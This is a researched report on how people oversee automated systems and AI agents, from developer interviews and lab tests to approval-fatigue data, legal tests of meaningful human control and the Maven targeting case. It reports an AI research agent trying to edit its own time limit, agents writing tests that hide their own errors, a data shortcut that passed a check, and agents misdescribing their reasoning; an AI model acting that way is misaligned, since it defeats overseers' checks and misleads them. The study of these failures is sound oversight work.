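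A successful appeal may change nothing for the next person. Robodebt's tribunal members were independent, had the relevant facts, and could cancel a debt, which is more than most reviewers of automated decisions can do. But they could not stop the department from sending out the same calculation the following week. The royal commission recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal decisions with wider implications, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also proposed a public body that could audit automated systems without waiting for a complaint.

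## How do people oversee AI agents?

The systems described so far mostly produce one output per case, such as a risk score, a mark on a scan or a debt notice. An AI agent takes a goal from its user, makes a plan and carries it out with software tools, for example by editing files, running programs or filling in forms on websites. Whoever oversees an agent has to judge a sequence of actions as well as a result.

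An agent's actions need separate attention because it can do harm before there is anything to review, for example by deleting a file. It can also reach an acceptable result in an unacceptable way. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes tests of the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments exceeded the time limit the testers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the results could easily have missed this.

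Long sequences also give an agent more chances to make small mistakes. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Real agents correct many of their own mistakes, but an uncorrected early mistake can make the later steps wrong too.

### How experienced developers do it

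Most of the evidence concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen of them had been programming for at least seven years, and all but one used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. This was unplanned and happened because developers at other firms were bound by non-disclosure agreements and hesitated to take part. The interviews lasted about an hour each, and the researchers did not watch anyone at work.

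The developers described four kinds of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts. The first is setting limits. A developer can write standing instructions, forbid the agent from using certain code libraries, or keep a "deny list" of things it must never delete. Some put a lot of work into this, while others used the default settings. One couldn't choose the model behind his agent because another team had set it up.

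The second way to oversee an agent is to plan the job with it. The developer asks for a plan, corrects it, and splits the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned a "hard lesson" from leaving an agent alone with a large project. The agent made an important technical decision in one place, then hours later forgot it and made a different one elsewhere. But developers found it hard to know how much detail to give. If they say that a journey includes a break, for instance, an agent may add only the stop, whereas an experienced programmer would realise that the user also needs to set how long it lasts.

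The third kind of oversight, watching the agent while it works, was rare. Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning during a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small. On software that customers relied on, an agent typically worked for between "a few dozen seconds" and a minute, so it was easier to wait and then check its work.

Watching the agents work also did little to help developers oversee them. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, and it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Another found that he could not correct an agent once it had gone off course, so he stopped it, rewrote his instructions and started again. Developers mostly noticed problems from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

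They talked most about the fourth kind, reviewing the work afterwards. How strictly they reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that she only needed for a demonstration. Later, when she wanted to change something as small as a font size, she had to spend quite some time understanding code she hadn't written. Reviewers also had to start again after every correction, since an agent asked to fix one problem might change several other files.

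### Four shortcuts

Reading everything an agent produces would use up most of the time it saves, so the developers took shortcuts when they reviewed its work.

The people overseeing agents often checked an agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what the agent did in between. Checking a plan helps catch misunderstandings early, but it can't reveal when an agent departs from the plan, as the AI Scientist did when it tried to extend its own time limit.

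They also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Several of them pointed out that this works only if the tests are good. Agents often write the tests too. Suppose a developer asks for a late fee on bills that are more than 30 days old. The agent misreads this as 30 days or more, writes the code accordingly, and adds a test that expects a fee on day 30. The test passes because the code contains the same mistake. One developer thought people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. People would then oversee the tests instead of the code, and somebody would still have to notice that charging a fee on day 30 was wrong.

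A third shortcut was to skim. One developer looked over the names and inputs of the new functions and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. He would probably notice an unnecessary function this way but miss a subtle error in a function's code.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another gave the same instructions to two agents and felt safer if their answers matched. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but agents trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

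Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for the first three, which save effort on work the developer could check in more depth if something looked wrong. The fourth is harder to defend because it relaxes scrutiny where the developer is least able to recognise a mistake. The researchers didn't measure how many errors got through, so their study can't show how much any of the four matters.

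### One fly for the whole group

At a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh observed people who had more reason to examine an agent's steps. These biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

In one task, the agent had to use software-tracked data from an experiment to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light near them was on and when it was off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group. The agent's results fell within the margin of error the team had set, and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded.

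The team then looked at how the agent had reached its answer. Passi and Singh describe the agent as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". It had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

Suppose, for example, that four flies move at 4, 10.2, 11 and 14.8 millimetres per second when the light is on, an average of 10. An agent that uses only the second fly reports 10.2, which passes a check that allows an error of 0.5. If it had used only the first fly, it would have reported 4 and failed. Even the passing answer doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before concluding that the light had an effect.

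The team could compare the agent's answer with a correct one because it was running a test. In a real experiment nobody knows the answer beforehand, so a plausible number from a single fly might go straight into a paper. The team also had the time and motive to look further because testing agents was its job.

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, described another mistake that is easy to miss. The agent had to label each frame of a video by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can shift every label by one frame. If the leg stays on the ground for ten frames at a time, most labels will still be right and the graph will look normal. But the labels will be wrong when the leg lands or lifts off, which may be what the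 scientist wants to study.

Ryo relied on a few signs to check the work. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines for them on a graph don't rise and fall in turn, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh present this as an example of live monitoring, but the team ran the agents and examined the outputs and records afterwards, without watching continuously. The example therefore shows only what a useful live display might contain.

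The team also disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. A short prompt gave it the goal and the data, while a long one added intermediate steps and helpful code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. Supplying the method is a sensible form of control for someone who only wants the work done properly, but a scientist who has to write out every step has delegated much less than she hoped. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

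### The price of reading everything

Reviewing an agent's steps can take more time than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five agents that divide the work. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read it.

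A reviewer does not need to read the log for this question, because anyone can check the answer against a list of presidents' birthplaces. The fruit fly result was only as reliable as the method that produced it, so checking it means reading the log. A reviewer therefore has to know which kind of task she has, and the difficult tasks are likely to have longer logs.

A summary would be quicker to read, but if the agent writes it, the reviewer has to trust the agent's account of what it did. Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong. They want developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Without something like this, they argue, a pause button is little help because the user can't tell when to press it.

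### Approving and interrupting

Usage data cover far more people than fieldwork, but in less depth. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users grant 93 per cent of these requests, according to *the human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article. Like any agreement rate, this figure does not show whether anyone read the requests or how many of the approved actions were mistakes.

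Users can avoid approval requests by turning them off or by confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic's newer "auto mode" uses software to block dangerous actions instead of asking the user about each one. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in August 2026 that this was better than expecting people to click "OK" every few steps. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A user who approves one step at a time may also miss such an attack, because each step can look reasonable by itself.

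Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those who had used it 750 times, this rose to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

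Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have changed from gates into switches. Anthropic therefore advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the developers' accounts of their shortcuts give it some independent support.

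The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of close attention than it appears. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical information. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without reading any of its work. In another 7 per cent, the user had received enough help.

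Refusing a request is also an intervention, but it doesn't count as an interruption. Experienced users receive fewer requests, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals, and the total number of interventions could have gone up or down. Experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 was averaging about five a day. Those who found the agent unreliable had presumably given up long before then. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more input.

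Data from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models are less reassuring. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many. Claude did this classification too and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. But someone may have reviewed the work later, outside the records Anthropic could see.

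Software development may also make oversight look easier than it will be in other fields. Developers can test and read code before release, so a review after the agent finishes can still prevent harm. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its wider sample as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

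### Counting code changes

About 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

The figure measures whether a person was involved in a change, not whether anyone checked it. A programmer who tells an agent to try a different approach has steered the change, even if she never reads the result. The figure also does not show which changes people worked on. The other 12 per cent could be trivial corrections or important features, and somebody may have reviewed them and found nothing to add. The figure may also soon be out of date. In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities,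 according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Outsiders can look for signs of review on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Changes there usually arrive as pull requests, proposals that someone can discuss before merging them. In a preliminary index, Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5 per cent of 268 merged pull requests made by agents. The sample is small, and the person who set the agent to work may have read the code without recording a review.

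A much larger study, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people are more cautious when the stakes are higher. It examined more than 33,000 pull requests by agents. Those related to security took longer to get through review, and people merged them less often. Reviewers may have looked at them more carefully, or the changes may have been harder to understand or worse.

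The amount of code is also growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers release eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. They may well spend more time on review than before, since they write less code themselves, but they would need eight times as long to read it all as carefully.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

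Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare, difficult cases the machine can't handle.

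Their argument has three steps. First, an agent's user has to do a job and supervise the agent at the same time, and after approving many routine requests, she pays less attention to them. Second, over a longer period, she loses skills because the agent does the work that used to keep them sharp. Some radiation oncology staff said this had happened to them. Third, her approvals may affect the agent, because companies often train and evaluate their systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training could favour such plans, and users would scrutinise them even less.

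Good evidence supports the first step, including some from Anthropic. The evidence for the second is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' own accounts, research on other kinds of automation, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures whether people who have used agents for a year miss more of their mistakes. Someone who reviews code all day may get better at reviewing it even while getting worse at writing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the third step as a potential feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

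Samir Passi is also an author of the developer interviews and the laboratory fieldwork. Mitchell and her co-authors rely on the interviews at several points, so the three publications don't independently confirm one another.

Mitchell and her co-authors doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, they argue, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works through a plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. They partly agree with the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but a tired user may not study an explanation any more closely than the plan.

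Mitchell and her co-authors suggest watching for a decline in how often people disagree with an agent, which could mean they have started to go along with whatever it does. In Anthropic's data, however, people interrupted Claude Code more as they gained experience with it. This is evidence against the idea that people drift into accepting everything, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill, which could take years, because the heaviest users in the data had used the product for at most five months.

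People who intervene selectively also have to notice when to intervene. The developers in the 2025 interviews relied on signs such as long runs and failed tests. These signs might not have helped in the fruit fly case, where the agent produced a tidy file with numbers in the expected range.

Agents have improved considerably since those interviews. According to Anthropic, they can now delegate hours of work to other agents, so developers may have more than a minute's work to check at a time. But better agents also make it reasonable to relax oversight somewhat. Anthropic found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

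Suppose an older agent makes a mistake in one task out of 10 and a careful developer catches 90% of those mistakes, so one task in 100 still ends with an error. If a newer agent makes a mistake in one task out of 200, she'll end up with half as many errors even if she stops checking. But she may be worse off if she also gives the agent much bigger jobs, because each mistake could do more damage and she'll have had less practice at spotting them.

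## What would make human control meaningful?

A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading an agent's requests and a Cigna doctor who signs refusals in batches are both in the loop, but few people would say that either controls the outcome. "Meaningful human control" is a common name for what they lack. Campaigners used the phrase about weapons in the early 2010s, and philosophers and lawyers have since developed their own tests, which don't always agree about who controls what.

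### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012. In *Killer Robots* (2013), it made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Later that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it asked governments at what point control stops being meaningful. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at minimum, be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

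The phrase caught on, but often without the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that people were using the phrase to mean control over a weapon system, over its most important functions, or over a single attack. Suppose a commander switches on an air defence weapon for six hours over a stretch of sea, and it fires at 30 objects. She controlled the weapon because she chose where and when to use it, but whether she controlled the attacks depends on whether firing at 30 objects counts as one attack or 30.

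The United States chose different words. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and kinds of warfare. It also said that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they don't control it manually. On this reading, the commander with the air defence weapon may have exercised enough judgment when she switched it on.

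The American wording is looser but came with more procedure. The military has to test these weapons in realistic conditions, train people in their limits, and make the controls easy to understand. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve any autonomous weapon the directive covers, once before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an emergency. Article 36 later explained its own phrase in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), which lists the elements as predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment and intervention, and accountability.

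### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, for a person to be responsible for an action, the process that leads to it must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help sees the reason to go out but can't act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process through which people act, so the two requirements become conditions that a system must meet.

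They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond reliably to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. Their example of a system that fails this condition is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

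The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. This person doesn't have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

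A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates the two conditions. Its software stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment. The agency wants to stop paying people who have found work or moved abroad, but not people who are ill. The software receives only the word "attended" or "missed", so when a claimant misses her appointment because she is in hospital, it stops her payments.

The software fails the tracking condition because it would have done the same if she had emigrated. If the agency lets hospitals report admissions and the software then holds off, the software will track this reason even if no official ever opens her file.

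Tracing fails in a different way. The programmer knows that the software can't detect illness but assumes that staff check each case before the money stops. The manager, who knows she will have to answer for the suspensions, assumes that the software allows for illness. Between them they have the necessary knowledge, but neither has all of it, and one conversation would fix that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in knowledge between people who program a weapon and a commander who overestimates it.

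But suppose the programmer tells the manager about the flaw, and she keeps the software because it saves money. She now understands both the system and her responsibility, so the tracing condition is met. The tracking condition may be met too, since the software does what she wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result in a military example. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows can't obey the laws of war has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason. This makes sense if the purpose is to establish who is responsible. But it means an organisation can't use meaningful control, in this sense, as evidence that its system treats people well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that control is not sufficient for that.

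The case also shows the account's main weakness, which is that it doesn't settle whose reasons count. If the law exempts people in hospital, the legislature's reasons seem more relevant than the manager's, and the software fails the tracking condition after all. Two people could agree on every fact about the agency and still disagree about whether anyone has meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this and regard it as a disagreement about values that a definition can't resolve.

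Neither condition requires a person to review each case. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control earlier, but they doubt that today's commanders understand these weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess before using one, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately.

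### Whether a machine decided alone

Data protection law addresses the narrower question of whether a machine made a particular decision by itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply in some cases, such as when the person consents or a contract makes the decision necessary.

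An organisation could escape this rule by paying someone to approve decisions without really reviewing them. A researcher who testified to Canadian MPs, in a hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, called this "quasi-automation" and described people who look at a decision for three to five seconds so that their employer can say a human made it. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidance on Article 22, which requires oversight to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The Cigna doctors had the authority but didn't open the patient's file, so their reviews would probably not meet this standard.

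The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to earlier stages of the pipeline in December 2023. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that sells scores therefore can't avoid the rule merely because a human is involved at a later stage. But whether its scores fall under Article 22 now depends partly on how carefully another company's staff use them, and it may have no way of knowing that.

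Britain still regulates solely automated decisions separately, but it has relaxed the rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling when judging this. The Act allows most of these decisions as long as people can find out about them, comment on them, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive information, such as health data. An employer that can show meaningful involvement avoids these safeguards, so it has a reason to exaggerate its reviewers' role.

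In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the British regulator, says that a recruiter who makes the final decision about each candidate is meaningfully involved, but the employer has to ensure this happens for every candidate, "not just those who score highly". People who only help to design or configure the model don't count. By this standard, as in Binns and Veale's analysis, MultiCo's rejections were fully automated whenever no person reviewed the candidate, however carefully the HR team chose the threshold.

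Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reach the opposite conclusion, because in their account a manager who understands the threshold and takes responsibility for it can provide the control. The ICO's test seems better for the sales manager's intern, who needed someone to look at his file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is better for asking who should answer for the whole recruitment system, which reviewing every file doesn't settle.

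### Whether someone could prevent harm

The EU's AI Act is meant to reduce the risks of a system, whether or not it makes the final decision. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that a person can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances call for it, the overseer must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
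- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. There are some exceptions for police and border authorities.

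None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A provider can document the abilities in Article 14 without showing that anyone uses them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that people can reliably perform such duties. Banks (2026) objects in *Humans-around-the-loop* that Article 14 focuses on one designated person and the machine, when oversight also depends on relations between people. At Duke, for example, a sepsis alert had no effect until a nurse persuaded a doctor to listen.

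The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argues that a reviewer who knows only what the system has produced is likely to repeat it. It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form an objective view.

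Crick, a scientific adviser at a government department writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view, and enough time. An official may be certain that a benefit claim is genuine but have no power to pay it before the claimant's rent is due.

Beyond the role of the reviewer, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that large AI developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm. It says that people often don't know AI is being used on them, and wants a new AI law and a regulator. The law would require organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and for what purpose, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The government missed its deadline to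 respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government has made no commitments.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, tried to replace such lists with a definition. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

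- **Causal power:** the person can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who hasn't slept may lack this, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
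- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the same power and knowledge to mark down applicants of colour.

The first three conditions are also a standard account of moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The racist overseer is responsible for what he does, but he isn't overseeing the system effectively. Employers can't give overseers good intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests overseers are more likely to have them if they find the work satisfying.

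The definition helps diagnose failures. Cigna's doctors had causal power but little epistemic access, and a nurse at Duke who knew a patient was ill couldn't order treatment. It also helps explain why some safeguards backfire. Making people account for their decisions can keep them attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. The Home Office's requirement to explain only rejections creates this incentive.

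The definition is less useful for predicting success. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could choose any diagnosis, had the x-ray, and presumably wanted to get it right, but the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Sterz and her colleagues could answer that the radiologists lacked epistemic access because they didn't know how much weight to give the AI. That may be true, but nobody could have known it without measuring the results. If "sufficient" knowledge means whatever knowledge turns out to be enough, an organisation can't use the definition to certify its reviewers in advance.

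The table compares what the tests demand. A dash means that something isn't among a test's explicit conditions.

| Test | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moyes, on weapons | Accurate information for the user | Enough to judge and intervene | – | To intervene | – | Accountability to a standard |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | What the system can do and cause | – | Able to understand it | – | – | Someone knows it is theirs |
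| GDPR guidance | All relevant data | – | To change the decision | To change the decision | More than a token gesture | – |
| UK Act, as the ICO applies it to hiring | – | – | – | To decide on every candidate | – | – |
| EU AI Act | The system's limits and output | – | Competence and training | To override or stop | Awareness of automation bias | Duties for provider and deployer |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Enough for an informed view | – | – | – | A view the output hasn't simply shaped | With whoever can best prevent harm |
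| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access | Pressure is a risk factor | A help, outside the definition | Causal power | A help, outside the definition | Follows from power, knowledge and self-control |

Time is the most neglected column, although too little time was the clearest cause of rubber-stamping at Cigna. Lawmakers may leave it out because the right amount varies widely from case to case. It is also the most expensive requirement, because an organisation has to pay for every extra minute of review, while writing authority into a job description costs nothing.

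### The person who takes the blame

If an organisation gives a person responsibility without the other things in the table, that person may be blamed for a failure they could hardly have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) developed this idea from two well-known accidents and named it after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, a network of ethnographers in industry, describes her work.

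At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Other readings suggested that there was too much water in the system, so the operators cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. They had plenty of causal power but lacked epistemic access to the reactor's state, so they used that power in a way that made the accident worse.

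The other accident was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 from Brazil to France, which Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) calls the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable readings and little practice at that altitude. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The stall alarm made things worse because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

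The pilots therefore had control of the plane but lacked good information and, probably, the skill to manage without it. They were partly to blame, since the alarm had also sounded for almost a minute while the plane was stalling. Elish's point still holds, because the people nearest to an accident can deserve some blame and yet receive too much of it, while those who designed the alarm and the training attract less attention.

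In a third case, which MIT Technology Review compares with flight 447, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018, after its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver could have braked and knew she was supposed to watch the road, so the failure was largely one of self-control. But her job was to stare at a road for hours while a machine drove, which is the kind of dull work Sterz and colleagues warn about.

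Making the nearest person responsible has some advantages. *Why blame humans?*, from the University of Waterloo, explains that American regulations hold pilots responsible for a plane even while software is flying it. Everyone then knows whom to ask, and the pilot has a strong reason to check the equipment. The rule becomes unfair when the person can't get the information or practice needed to follow it. Tracing offers some protection because it requires the person an organisation names to understand the system, or at least be in a position to.

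People who oversee a system without a meaningful choice may sense that something is wrong. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the drone's crash. Because the experiment measured feelings of responsibility, it can't establish how responsible participants actually were.

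### A thousand targets in a day

The debate about meaningful control began with weapons that might choose their own targets, but the most prominent case in 2026 involved software that helps people choose targets. The United States used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

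Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI for the strike. The Pentagon investigated it but had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

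This evidence comes from journalists, officials and company executives, several of whom have a strong interest in where the blame falls. Nobody has studied these targeting teams ethnographically, as Waardenburg studied the Dutch police, so it is uncertain what the people who approved the strikes read, whom they asked or what they rejected.

The number of targets doesn't fill that gap. A day has 1,440 minutes, so 1,000 strikes in a day means one about every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that each target got 86 seconds of review, but that would be true only if one team did all the reviewing, one target at a time, on the day itself. If the work happened in parallel, the average is:

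review time per target = number of teams × minutes each team worked ÷ number of targets

Fifty teams working 12 hours each would have an average of 36 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. The military may also have selected and checked many of the targets weeks before the war. But if one commander had to give final approval to all of them within the day, he or she could spend an average of at most 86 seconds on each, however long others had spent on the file. The public figures don't show how the work was divided.

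More time might not have saved the school either. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer could have studied the file for an hour and still believed the building was a military target. The outcome depended on whether anyone compared the file with a recent image or another source, and whether warnings reached someone who could stop the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a military system that has to establish whether children are present at a target. If the press reports are right, the targeting process failed that condition at Minab, even if a person made the final decision.

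Amodei's statement can therefore be true without showing that human control was meaningful. It puts a human at the final step, but doesn't establish what that person knew or how easily they could have refused. Palantir could also be right that its software worked as designed, since software can process old information correctly and still produce an outdated result. Tracing responsibility would mean finding out who knew the information was old and whether they understood that addressing the problem was their job.

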